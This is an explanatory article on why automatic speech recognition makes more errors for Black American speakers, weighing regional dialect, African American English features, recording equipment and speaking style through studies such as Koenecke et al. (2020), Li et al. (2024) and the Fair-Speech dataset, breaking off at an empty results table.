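# Regional Dialect and Race as Explanations of Speech Recognition Error Gaps

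## What are the competing explanations for speech recognition gaps?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It is used in phone assistants, video captioning and medical dictation, and its accuracy varies between groups of speakers. The best-known American comparison, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), found that five companies' systems made nearly twice as many errors on Black speakers from the East as on white speakers from California. Newer systems still have such gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which evaluated systems from 2021 to 2025, found that accuracy on minority varieties of English can improve but was still lower on average than on Mainstream US English.

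The cause of such a gap is harder to establish than its existence. The Black and white speakers in a study may have come from different places, differed in whether they speak an ethnic dialect, talked about different topics, or used different microphones. Any one of these differences can raise error rates on its own.

### Error rates and how systems work

Researchers usually report accuracy as a word error rate (WER). They line up the system's output with a human transcript, called the reference, and count the words that the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). They then divide by the number of words in the reference, N:

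WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference reads "she is walking to the store" and the output reads "she walking to a store". The output omits "is" (one deletion) and replaces "the" with "a" (one substitution). Two errors in six reference words give a WER of 0.33. If that were one group's rate and another group's were 0.20, the gap would be 13 percentage points.

WER depends on the reference transcript as well as on the system. Some Americans say "she walking to the store", which is grammatical in their dialect. If the transcriber writes this down verbatim, a system that outputs "she is walking" has made an insertion error. If the transcriber adds the "is" out of habit, the same output counts as correct. Researchers therefore standardise both the transcript and the system's output before they count errors. Koenecke and colleagues, for instance, changed "aks" to "ask" and "gonna" to "going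 to", and deleted "um" and "uh".

Older ASR systems had three main parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimated which speech sounds the audio contained. A pronunciation dictionary linked those sounds to words, and a language model, trained on text, estimated how probable each sequence of words was. The system then searched for the word sequence W with the highest product of P(X | W), the probability of the audio X given those words, and P(W), the probability of the words themselves. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) explains that engineers trained these parts separately and curated the dictionary by hand. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes current "end-to-end" systems as a single neural network that learns from transcribed recordings and directly estimates the probability of the text given the audio, sometimes with an extra language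 model.

Unfamiliar pronunciations and unfamiliar sentence patterns can both cause errors when a system transcribes dialect speech. Older systems handled sounds and word order in separate parts, so researchers could investigate which part was at fault. In an end-to-end system, a single network learns both, so researchers have to infer the cause from the errors.

### Regional and ethnic dialects

A regional dialect is a variety of a language associated with a place, while an ethnic dialect is associated with an ethnic community and may differ from place to place. People in the same region may also speak differently depending on their ethnicity. Pittsburgh is known for the pronunciation "dahntahn" for "downtown", but Labov (2014), in *The role of African Americans in Philadelphia sound change*, cites a Pittsburgh study in which white speakers used that vowel 21% of the time and Black speakers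 7%.

African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL), is the ethnic dialect at issue in most American research on ASR. Many, but not all, African Americans speak it. Its differences from other English follow rules and are not slips. For example, AAE speakers can leave out "is" and "are", but *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) notes that they do so only in the present tense and only where other Americans could use a contraction. They can say "she happy" because "she's happy" is possible, but they keep the "is" in "I know who she is", where it can't be contracted. AAE speakers also use "be" for habitual actions, so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, according to *African American English*, a survey chapter in APiCS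 Online, an atlas of language structures.

Labov writes that studies found the grammar of AAE to be remarkably similar in cities from New York to Los Angeles, but that its pronunciation varies a good deal by region. One large difference is how often speakers drop "r" after a vowel, so that "four" sounds like "foe" or "fo-uh". Thomas (2007), in *Phonological and Phonetic Characteristics of African American Vernacular English*, reports rates among African Americans from close to zero in Columbus, Ohio, to 90% or more in New York City. Only some of this variation follows the speech of white neighbours.

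A person's race also doesn't determine whether they speak AAE. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, a page from a University of Oregon project, describes African American speech as a continuum. Some African Americans speak something close to mainstream white English, and some people who are not African American use AAE features. Thomas writes that middle-class speakers mostly avoid the more stigmatised grammar, but that many of their pronunciations may not differ meaningfully from those of working-class speakers. Some speakers use AAE only with people they are close to. ORAAL gives the example of Foxy Boston, a Black teenager whom linguists studied in the 1990s, who used more AAE features with a Black interviewer than with a white one. A recording of her therefore captures only one of the ways she speaks, and an error rate computed from it depends on the occasion as well as the speaker.

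### Four explanations of a gap

Regional dialect could explain why a study finds more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. A system whose training recordings cover some regions poorly will make more errors on people from those regions, whether they are Black or white. If the study drew its Black speakers from those regions, the result will look like a racial gap. If this explanation is right, the gap should close when Black and white speakers come from the same city, because both groups would share the local dialect.

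That prediction assumes that Black and white speakers from the same city share a regional dialect, which isn't always true. Labov analysed the vowels of 36 Black Philadelphians and compared them with those of white residents. White speakers in the city traditionally use one vowel in "mad" and "bad" and a different one in "sad". Among the Black speakers, this distinction had practically disappeared, and several other vowels had moved in the opposite direction from those of white speakers. Labov links these differences to residential segregation, which leaves Black and white children with little contact. If a system did badly on the traditional white Philadelphia vowels, white speakers' error rates would rise too, and the gap between the groups could be small even if the system had real difficulty with AAE.

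If ethnic dialect is the cause, the errors come from features of AAE, and the gap should persist when all the speakers are from the same city. It should also grow with the number of AAE features a person uses and nearly vanish for Black speakers who use few of them. Since AAE has core features that are shared across regions, similar gaps should appear in different cities, with some variation where the local form of AAE differs.

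Recording conditions are another serious possible explanation. Room echo, background noise, a worn cassette or heavy file compression all change the sound before any software processes it. If one project recorded the Black speakers and another recorded the white speakers, a difference in equipment can be mistaken for a difference in speech. Comparing speakers from a single city does little to rule this out. If recording conditions cause the gap, it should disappear when one team records everyone in the same way, but persist when two teams use different equipment in the same city. Even shared equipment may not affect everyone equally. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias in speech software, cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

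The remaining explanation is that speakers differ in topic, style, class and age. People who talk about their home town use names that systems get wrong. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, found "Humboldt" transcribed as "humble". Relaxed talk also contains more shortened words and false starts than careful talk. If these differences produce the gap, it should shrink within a city once researchers compare people of similar age and class who are discussing similar subjects in a similar setting. This explanation is hard to separate from ethnic dialect, though. ORAAL reports that social status was the factor most closely associated with language differences in a study of Black residents of Detroit in the 1960s, and that speakers tend to use fewer AAE features in formal interviews. Differences in class or style may therefore raise the error rate by changing how much AAE people speak.

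More than one of the four explanations can be true at once. Suppose the gap is 16 percentage points between Black speakers in one region and white speakers in another, but 10 points when a single team records both groups in one city. Regional dialect might account for the six-point difference, but so might equipment or topic, because using a single team also removes any difference in equipment and perhaps in topic.

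### Confounders, mediators and overlap

Three statistical terms help distinguish the competing explanations. A confounder is a factor that is associated with group membership and independently affects the error rate, so its effect can be mistaken for the group's. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because more of them smoke. A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects the error rate. For example, people who drink coffee late are tired the next day because they sleep less. Overlap means that every compared group is present at every level of a factor, and without it nobody can control for that factor. If Anna ran only on wet days and Ben only on dry ones, nobody can tell from their times who is faster in the same weather.

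Recording equipment is a typical confounder. Ethnic dialect is better seen as a mediator, since growing up in a Black community makes a person more likely to learn AAE, and AAE may then raise the error rate. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from health records, advise researchers to adjust for confounders but warn that adjusting for mediators distorts the estimate of the effect. A study that compares only Black and white speakers with equally few AAE features therefore estimates how much of the racial gap remains without dialect differences, which is not a more accurate measure of the gap itself. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator; they also need to know the mechanism, as *Common mistakes in biostatistics* points out.

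By contrast, researchers can check for overlap in the data, but it is hard to achieve. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that overlap must hold for each combination of the controlled factors. A study that controls for city, age and class together needs, for example, older working-class speakers of both races in every city, and a collection of a few dozen interviews soon has too few of them.

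### Three meanings of "racial bias"

Researchers who agree on all the causes of a gap could still disagree about whether it is racial bias, because "racial bias" has at least three meanings.

It can mean that the system makes more errors on Black speakers than on white speakers, whatever the reason. Lin and colleagues call this kind of harm a service disparity, meaning that a product works markedly worse for one social group.

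It can also mean different treatment of identical speech. An ASR system normally receives audio and no label for the speaker's race, so whether it treats identical speech differently depends on what counts as identical. Two people who read the same sentence aloud in different accents produce the same words but different sounds. A difference in their error rates is unequal treatment if identical speech means the same words, but not if it also requires the same pronunciation.

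The phrase can also refer to a difference that developers' choices produced, intentionally or not. Developers decide which recordings and texts to collect, which to discard and which speakers to test on. Mojarad and Tang cite an analysis which found that AAE made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models, and that common quality filters removed AAE more often than mainstream American English.

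Ordinary cases can fit some of these meanings but not others. Suppose developers tested a system only on Californians, and it does badly on every Southern accent. In a sample where the Black speakers are Southern and the white speakers are Californian, the system will show a racial gap in outcomes, and the developers' choices will have contributed to it, even if the system makes exactly as many errors on white Southerners as on Black Southerners.

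## Why could the best-known study not separate race from region?

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged that their Black speakers all lived in the East and their white speakers all lived in California, but they still gave two reasons for attributing the gap to AAE. One reason is weak, and the other depends on something they did not measure.

Their results describe products from spring 2019, when they ran the tests, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*. They used the paid online services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and built an iOS app to reach Apple's free one. They could not find out whether assistants such as Siri and Alexa ran on the same software. Systems have grown a great deal since then. Mojarad and Tang give the example of OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours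 of transcribed speech. They also cite evaluations from 2024 in which Whisper and other newer models still performed unevenly for AAE speakers. *Connecting the Dots* found a statistically significant narrowing of the gap in only two of its eight datasets, but those datasets mostly cover people who speak English as a second language, so they don't show whether the gap for AAE speakers has closed.

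### How the study worked

The 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews. They lived in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black town in eastern North Carolina; in Washington, DC; and in Rochester, a mid-sized city in western New York. The 42 white speakers came from Voices of California, a project that documents English across the state. They lived in Sacramento, the state capital, and in Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area in the north.

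Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee was talking. They left out anyone aged 18 or under and recordings with a lot of background noise. This gave them about 4,400 snippets from each group.

Age and gender also affect accuracy, so the researchers then matched the two sets. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a snippet came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They paired each snippet with one from the other group that had almost the same probability, and dropped snippets that had no match. This left 2,141 snippets in each group, 19.8 hours of audio in total. The matched sets had very similar mixes of age, gender and snippet length, so these factors can't explain much of the gap.

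The average WER across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors (0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers) and Apple's the most (0.45 and 0.23). If a WER above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The average WER was 0.41 for Black men, 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women.

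These averages combine sites with very different error rates. The table gives the median WER at each site (half of the site's snippets had a lower rate) and a measure of how much AAE people there used.

| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
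| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 0.18 | not measured |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 0.15 | not measured |

### Rochester and dialect density

The median WER for Black speakers from Rochester was only two percentage points higher than for white speakers from Sacramento, and 11 points lower than for Black speakers from Washington. The extra errors in Princeville and Washington therefore came from something that not all Black speakers share, and the size of the overall gap depends on which towns the sample included. Going by the medians, the gap would have been two to five points if all the Black speakers had come from Rochester, and 20 or more if they had all come from Princeville.

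To find out why Rochester was different, the researchers measured dialect density, which is the number of dialect features in a snippet divided by its number of words. A linguist familiar with AAE listened to 150 snippets, 50 from each eastern site, and noted every AAE feature of pronunciation or grammar. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted five features:

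- The speaker dropped the final consonant of "at".
- The "th" of "that" was closer to a "d".
- The "r" in "Enterprise" became a vowel.
- "Name" had no plural "-s".
- "Done" marked the change as completed.

The sentence has 13 words, so its dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38. Two other sociolinguists each rescored ten of the snippets, and their scores correlated with the originals at 0.92 and 0.74, so the measure doesn't depend too heavily on who does the scoring.

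On average, the Princeville speakers used about one AAE feature every five words, the Washington speakers one every 11 and the Rochester speakers one every 21. The sites with more AAE also had more errors, and individual snippets with more AAE tended to have more errors too. Black men averaged 0.13 AAE features per word and Black women 0.096, and the men also had more errors.

The systems may have done well on the Rochester speakers because those speakers used little AAE, but the Rochester sample has only 13 people. According to Kendall and Farrington's *CORAAL User Guide* (2018), the linguist Sharese King interviewed the Rochester speakers for a dissertation and supplied a selection of them to the corpus, chosen to cover both genders and three age groups. In Washington, the interviewers looked for people in three class groups as well as four age groups, but the guide gives no class groups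 for Rochester or Princeville. The speakers from the three places are therefore not comparable samples of their communities, and nobody can use the corpus's categories to check whether the Rochester group was unusually middle-class.

King's research suggests that the choice of speakers could matter a good deal. In a talk for the University of Rochester's *Linguistics Colloquia Series* (2018), King described two local social types, the "mobile black professional" and the "hood kid", and found that each pronounced a particular vowel differently from other Black residents. A sample of 13 speakers that included many professionals might have a different error rate from one that included none. The interview setting may also have mattered, because Kendall and Farrington list Rochester accents among the topics, and questions about accents might make people speak more carefully. Koenecke and colleagues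 wrote that they had too few speakers at each site to tell whether the pattern reflected real geographic differences in dialect or the peculiarities of their sample.

### Vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation

Koenecke and colleagues also tried to work out which part of the software caused the error gap. If it was the language models, the Black speakers' words or grammar should have been harder to predict, whereas errors from the acoustic models should have come from how the speakers sounded.

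The researchers first checked whether the Black speakers had used more words that were missing from the systems' word lists, since a system can't transcribe a word that isn't on its list. The companies don't publish these lists, so the researchers reconstructed part of each one by collecting every word the system had produced in their tests. Google's reconstructed list had 8,852 words and covered at least 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers said and 98.6% of those that the white speakers said. Coverage was similar for the other four systems, so missing words can't account for the gap.

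Next they tested how predictable the word sequences were, using a measure called perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a transcript with the words x₁ to x_N, the perplexity is:

perplexity = exp( −[log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)] / (N − 1) )

If a model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if 50 words were equally likely at each step. A lower number means the text is easier to predict. The researchers had no access to the companies' language models, so they used three public ones instead, including OpenAI's GPT-2. Perplexity was lower for the Black speakers' words with all three models. With GPT-2, it was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

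That result is odd because the same models did worse on AAE grammar. The researchers took five phrases in which a Black speaker left out a form of "be" and compared each with a version that included it. GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305 and "he's a pastor" a perplexity of 67. It gave "where they from" 570 and "where are they from" 20. The smallest difference was 54 to 51, for a phrase about being able to fight for a cause.

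Koenecke and colleagues explain the contradiction partly by vocabulary. The Black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers 6,280, and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. AAE grammar was also rare in the recordings. The 150 coded snippets averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of pronunciation and half a grammatical feature. That is about one grammatical feature every 94 words, so a penalty for AAE grammar can easily go unnoticed in an average. The test is good evidence that language models didn't cause most of the gap, but it doesn't show how many errors occur when speakers use AAE grammar, such as "he a pastor".

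For the last test, the researchers looked for phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said, word for word. They found 206 of them, each five to eight words long, such as "and my mother was a". Since the wording was identical, neither vocabulary nor grammar could make one speaker's phrase harder than the other's. The systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers:

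| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Koenecke and colleagues call this gap as large as the one in the full sample. The ratio is about the same, but the difference is smaller. The simple averages of the two columns are about 0.19 and 0.10, a gap of roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 16 for the full snippets. The six-point reduction can't be credited to grammar, because these phrases were easier to transcribe for both groups, and the white speakers' error rate also fell by about half.

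The researchers concluded that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic models, and that the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. The matched phrases support the first part of that conclusion because their identical wording controls for vocabulary, but they don't show which differences in sound caused the errors. When someone from Princeville and someone from Sacramento both say "and my mother was a", the recordings differ in regional accent as well as in any features of AAE.

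The test was also limited to phrases that both a Black and a white speaker had said, which largely excluded phrases like "he a pastor". It therefore shows that pronunciation alone can produce a gap, but it doesn't rule out an effect of grammar.

### Why matching could not help

The researchers matched their snippets on age, gender and length, but they couldn't also match them on region because each of the five sites supplied speakers of only one race. For example, the data contained no white speakers from Princeville to match with the Black speakers from there.

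Adding place to the matching procedure would have made this obvious, because the matched sample would have been empty. The procedure matches snippets using a model's estimate of the probability that each came from a Black speaker. With place included, that probability would be practically 1 for every snippet from Princeville, Washington or Rochester and practically 0 for every snippet from California, so no two snippets from different groups would have similar probabilities.

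A little algebra shows what this means for the 16-point gap. Let r be the amount by which the systems' error rate is higher for people from the East than for Californians of the same race. Let the race effect be the difference between Black and white speakers from the same region, whether ethnic dialect or something else causes it. If the two effects simply add up, and nothing else differs between the groups, then:

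race effect = 0.16 − r

This is one equation with two unknowns, so different values of r fit the two averages equally well. If r is zero, the race effect is the full 16 percentage points. If r is 0.06, the race effect is 10 points, and if r is 0.16, there is no race effect. r could also be negative, meaning that the systems found Californians harder to understand than Easterners, and then the race effect would be larger than 16 points.

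Collecting more snippets from the same five places would make the 0.16 more precise but would not help determine r. A regression that included both race and region would not help either. Every Black speaker in the data is an Easterner and every white speaker is a Californian, so the two variables would be identical. The software could estimate only one coefficient for the two, and it would be the same whether the researchers labelled it "race" or "region".

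This is a complete failure of overlap, a condition some statisticians call positivity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, distinguishes combinations that can't exist from those a sample happens to lack. This sample merely lacked them. There are plenty of white Washingtonians and Black Californians, so recording them could have solved the problem. The guide also mentions the common fix of restricting the analysis to data where the groups overlap, but this study had no such data.

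Voices of California, the project that supplied the white speakers for the 2020 study, had also recorded Black Californians. King (2016), in *On Negotiating Racial and Regional Identities*, analysed its interviews with 12 Black residents of Bakersfield, in California's San Joaquin Valley, and compared their vowels with those of 18 white residents. Running the five systems on those interviews would have given some idea of how they handled Black Californians' speech, though only a rough one, since there were just 12 speakers and all of them had some college education.

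King's measurements also show how the effects of race and region can be hard to separate, even in a single sound. Many African Americans across regions share a vowel system in which the tongue is higher and further forward for the vowel in "bat", while in the California vowel shift the tongue is lower and further back. King found that Black speakers in Bakersfield had a more forward vowel than white speakers, but that younger Black speakers had shifted toward the Californian pronunciation. If an AAE speaker from the East and a white Californian say "bat" differently, part of the difference may therefore come from AAE and part from the California shift. A white North Carolinian without the shift would also differ from the white Californian.

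The Rochester data narrow the range of possible answers somewhat. Suppose the systems' error rates were 10 percentage points higher for everyone in the East. White people in Rochester would then have had an error rate of about 0.25 to 0.28, higher than the 0.20 for Black speakers there. That is possible, because Black and white residents of a city don't always share an accent, as Labov found in Philadelphia. But it would be surprising, so a large increase across the whole East is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't rule out a large increase limited to the South, because Rochester isn't in the South.

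### The researchers' two reasons for blaming AAE

Koenecke and colleagues wrote that at least some of the gap might reflect regional rather than ethnic variation, and they hoped future work would compare Black and white speakers from the same region. According to Stanford News, they also thought people with regional accents could face similar problems. However, they thought AAE better explained their own results.

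One of their reasons was that the two groups of white Californians had similar error rates, even though speech varies across California and Sacramento is a city while Humboldt County is rural. The rural speakers had slightly fewer errors, which makes it less likely that Princeville's high rate came simply from its being rural. But we can learn very little about r from this comparison, because r concerns the difference between California and the East, and both groups were Californian. Similarly, a system that did equally well on people from Glasgow and Edinburgh might still do worse on Londoners.

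The two sites were a weak test of regional variation even within California. The Voices of California project found more Southern influence on pronunciation and word choice in Bakersfield and Redding than on the coast, apparently because of Dust Bowl migration, according to KSL's news report *Stanford speech study comes to Sacramento*. Koenecke and colleagues sampled neither place. Including white speakers from Bakersfield would have given some indication of whether Southern-influenced speech raises error rates.

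Their other, stronger reason was the association between dialect density and errors. If AAE causes the gap, error rates should rise with the number of AAE features and approach those of white speakers where people use few of them, and both happened. The difference in error rates between Black men and Black women also supports this explanation, and it can't come from a contrast with California because the comparison includes no Californians. This evidence is less decisive, though, because men may also speak more casually than women, and the researchers cite earlier work that found slightly higher error rates for men in general.

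From Rochester to Washington to Princeville, the speakers used more AAE, but the sites also differed in other ways. The speakers lived progressively further south, and only the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette. The researchers fitted a single line through the snippets from all three sites. That line could slope upwards because snippets with more AAE features have more errors within each site, or because the sites differ in some other way that affects accuracy. Fitting a separate line for each site would have removed the differences between sites, but the lines would have been less certain, with only 50 snippets each.

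Koenecke and colleagues also measured dialect density only for the Black speakers, so they couldn't compare Black and white speakers who used the same number of dialect features. Other researchers can't easily make that comparison either. To protect the interviewees' privacy, Koenecke and colleagues released the error rates for the California snippets without the transcripts, so anyone who wants to look for those features in the white speakers' words has to obtain the recordings or transcripts some other way.

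Even a complete set of density scores might not separate race from region, because the measure counts every feature equally, whether only AAE speakers use it or their white neighbours do too. Mojarad and Tang point out that dialect density pools all features into one score, and that white Southerners also shorten "test" to "tes'", a familiar AAE feature. The association is good evidence for ethnic dialect if most of the features that caused errors belong to AAE alone. But if Black and white people in eastern North Carolina share many of those features, a high score partly measures how Southern a person sounds.

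## Could recording conditions explain the differences?

In the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, Princeville had the highest error rate, the most AAE and the only interviews recorded on cassette. Its extra errors could come from how people spoke, from the tape, or from both. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tried to find out which by using a documentary film about the town.

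### The Princeville tapes and the documentary

Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 on the 2021 release of CORAAL. They split the interviews into utterances and kept the intelligible ones in which only the interviewee was talking. Whisper's WER was 56% on the utterances from Princeville and 25% to 27% on those from Atlanta and Valdosta, in Georgia, where interviewers used digital recorders.

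The documentary, *This Side of the River*, shows Princeville residents talking about everyday topics, and its makers used professional equipment. Li and colleagues took 316 utterances by Black residents from it. Whisper's WER on these was 29%, 27 percentage points lower than on the tapes and close to the Georgia rates. Li and colleagues write that the film-makers interviewed people in almost the same way as the linguists had, and that recording quality was therefore the only important difference.

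That conclusion goes too far, because film-makers choose who appears and editors can cut passages that are hard to follow. Residents may also have spoken more carefully on camera, and many people use less AAE when speaking carefully. Li and colleagues didn't count dialect features in either set, so they can't rule out that the film's speakers used fewer of them. Copying the film's soundtrack onto a cassette and running Whisper on both versions would have isolated the effect of the equipment. Li and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend that future studies look at speaking style.

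The size of the difference also depends on how researchers split the audio. Whisper's WER on the Princeville interviews was 56% for single utterances, but 33% when Li and colleagues ran it on whole interviews, including the interviewers' speech. The film clips were also single utterances, so 56% is the right figure to compare them with, but the tape may affect WER less in longer recordings.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on CORAAL recordings. This reduced its average WER on other CORAAL utterances from 34% to 27%, but raised its WER on the documentary from 29% to 82%. If Whisper had learned AAE in general, it should have improved on the documentary too. It may instead have learned patterns specific to CORAAL, such as how the transcribers write or where the utterances begin and end. This result is little evidence about the effect of tape, because Li and colleagues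 left the encoder, the part of Whisper that processes the audio, unchanged.

### Confounding by provenance

CORAAL combines interviews from several projects, each with its own equipment, so place, language and audio quality change together. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance" and argue that recording quality is a confounder here, not part of how dialect affects the error rate.

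To check whether the language differed between sites, they trained a small language model on the transcripts from each of the seven subsets and tested it on the other six. These models predicted one character at a time instead of one word, which makes them better at handling unfamiliar words and spellings. They again measured perplexity, this time per character. A high score means a site's transcripts look unlike those from the other sites.

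The table combines these results with the recording dates that Mojarad and Tang list. The WERs are for whole interviews, and each perplexity is averaged over the six models trained elsewhere.

| Subset | Recorded | Equipment | WER | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 2003–04 | Cassette | 33.16% | 10.7 |
| Lower East Side, New York City | 2008–09 | Digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 26.55% | 7.0 |
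| Washington, DC (older) | 1968–69 | Reel-to-reel tape | 22.12% | 8.1 |
| Atlanta | 2017–18 | Digital | 21.05% | 8.5 |
| Washington, DC (newer) | 2015–17 | Digital | 19.78% | 8.2 |
| Valdosta | 2017–19 | Digital | 19.09% | 9.1 |
| Rochester | 2016–17 | Digital | 13.67% | 7.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about which sites three of the error rates belong to. One sentence lists the rates in an order that would give Rochester 33.16%, Princeville 26.55% and the Lower East Side 13.67%. The next gives 33.16% to Princeville and 26.55% to the Lower East Side, which leaves 13.67% for Rochester. The table uses the second version because it matches the order of the sites in the paper's description of the data and agrees with Rochester's low error rate in the 2020 study.

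The three subsets with the highest error rates are the two recorded on tape and the one without a microphone for the interviewee. If equipment made no difference, the chance of those three ranking highest would be 1 in 35. But third place was close, since the error rate for the old Washington tapes was only about one point higher than for the digital recordings from Atlanta.

The Lower East Side and Valdosta are more useful than Princeville for separating the effects of recording conditions from those of language, because Princeville had both the worst error rate and the most distinctive transcripts. The Lower East Side had the second-highest error rate even though its transcripts were the easiest to predict. Valdosta had the second-lowest error rate even though its transcripts were the second hardest to predict. Unusual wording therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause a high error rate,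 but a badly placed microphone might be.

Pronunciation could still explain the Lower East Side result. African Americans in New York City drop "r" at some of the highest rates that Thomas reports, but the character models used only spelling, and a transcript that spells "four" in the usual way doesn't show a dropped "r". Some of what makes Princeville unusual may be dialect that is common in the rural South. The model trained on Valdosta, which is rural and Southern like Princeville, predicted the Princeville transcripts best, with a perplexity of 9.0, and the one trained on the newer Washington interviews did worst, at 13.8. The Valdosta model may also have done best because rural people talk about similar things.

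### Old and new recordings from Washington

The two Washington subsets come from the same city, but one was recorded on tape and the other digitally. Whisper's WER was only 2.3 percentage points higher on the tapes, so it is unlikely that tape alone added 27 points in Princeville.

There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison, though. Reel-to-reel recorders differ from cassette recorders. The 2.3 points also come from whole interviews, and Li and colleagues report that Whisper did considerably worse on the old Washington tapes when they used single utterances. Almost 50 years separate the two sets of interviews, and the city's speech could have changed in that time. If the 1968 speech was easier for Whisper to transcribe, the comparison underestimates the errors caused by the tape, and if it was harder, the comparison overestimates them.

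The difference is also small enough to be chance. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that a study needs in each group:

n > 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference researchers want to detect, σ is how much error rates vary between speakers, and the two z values depend on how certain the researchers want to be. Herron and colleagues calculate that if σ is 0.15, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group. On the same assumptions, detecting a 2.3-point difference would take more than 600 per group. The two Washington subsets had 68 and 48 speakers.

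### Why a cassette can't explain the 2020 gap

Koenecke and colleagues knew about the Princeville cassettes but thought they were unlikely to affect the main results. They had good reason to think so, because the Washington interviews were digital and still had a median WER of 0.31, well above that of either group of white Californians. The cassettes may have widened the overall gap, but they can't explain the errors in Washington.

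The researchers also checked audio quality indirectly. Human transcribers had marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets, compared with 11% of those from California, so the CORAAL audio may have been slightly harder to hear. The results were nearly identical when the researchers removed these snippets.

Other differences in equipment could still matter, because one digital recording can be much worse than another. The Lower East Side interviews were digital and had almost twice Rochester's error rate. Different projects recorded Washington and California, and they may have placed microphones differently or worked in noisier rooms. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) compared CORAAL with another collection, using clips matched on age, gender and length, but also noted that recording quality and transcription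 practices might still contribute to the error rates.

Their systems had a WER of 46.3% on Princeville and 40.1% on Rochester, a difference of 6 points, compared with 18 between the medians in the 2020 study. The cassettes therefore either raised error rates only slightly or affected some systems much more than others.

### Fair-Speech and its phone recordings

A better way to reduce the role of equipment is to collect everyone's speech under one protocol. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-Speech, a dataset built this way at Meta. The researchers paid 593 people in the United States, including 180 Black and 124 white speakers, to record voice commands on mobile devices. Participants responded in their own words to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends. The dataset contains about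 26,500 recordings, which average seven seconds each.

Whisper large-v2 still had a higher WER for Black speakers (9.5%) than for white speakers (4.0%). Both rates are far lower than those for the interviews, which is unsurprising because short commands are easier to transcribe than relaxed conversation.

Speakers recorded under the same protocol can still have different microphones and levels of background noise. Herron and colleagues point out that Fair-Speech's low-income speakers were more likely to have recording problems. They therefore reanalysed the data with three systems, including a version of Whisper. They removed recordings in which the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the noise, and dropped speakers with extreme error rates. They then compared groups that differed in only one respect, such as Black and white women of the same age, income band and first language.

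Black speakers still had higher error rates than average, and white speakers had lower ones. Other differences disappeared. For example, Whisper large-v2 had made about twice as many errors on men as on women, but a disproportionate number of the men were Black. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women who were alike in other respects, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Because the racial gap in Fair-Speech remained, background noise is an unlikely explanation for it, although the researchers' filter wouldn't catch echo or heavy file compression.

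It isn't obvious that researchers should remove the effect of recording conditions in Fair-Speech, because participants made their own recordings. If Black participants had cheaper phones or noisier homes on average, they might have the same trouble when they use a voice assistant. Recording conditions would then be a mediator, and removing their effect would understate the errors these speakers face in daily life. In CORAAL, interviewers chose the recorders, so a bad tape isn't evidence of how well software works for people in Princeville.

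### Nine systems on the same recordings

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine systems on Fair-Speech in April 2026. Wav2Vec2 has no language model, and the three Whisper systems learned theirs from transcribed speech. The other five produce their transcripts with a large language model (LLM), a network already trained on huge amounts of text. Because most of that text is standard written English, the researchers wanted to know whether LLMs make systems less fair.

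All nine had a higher WER for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups in the data.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
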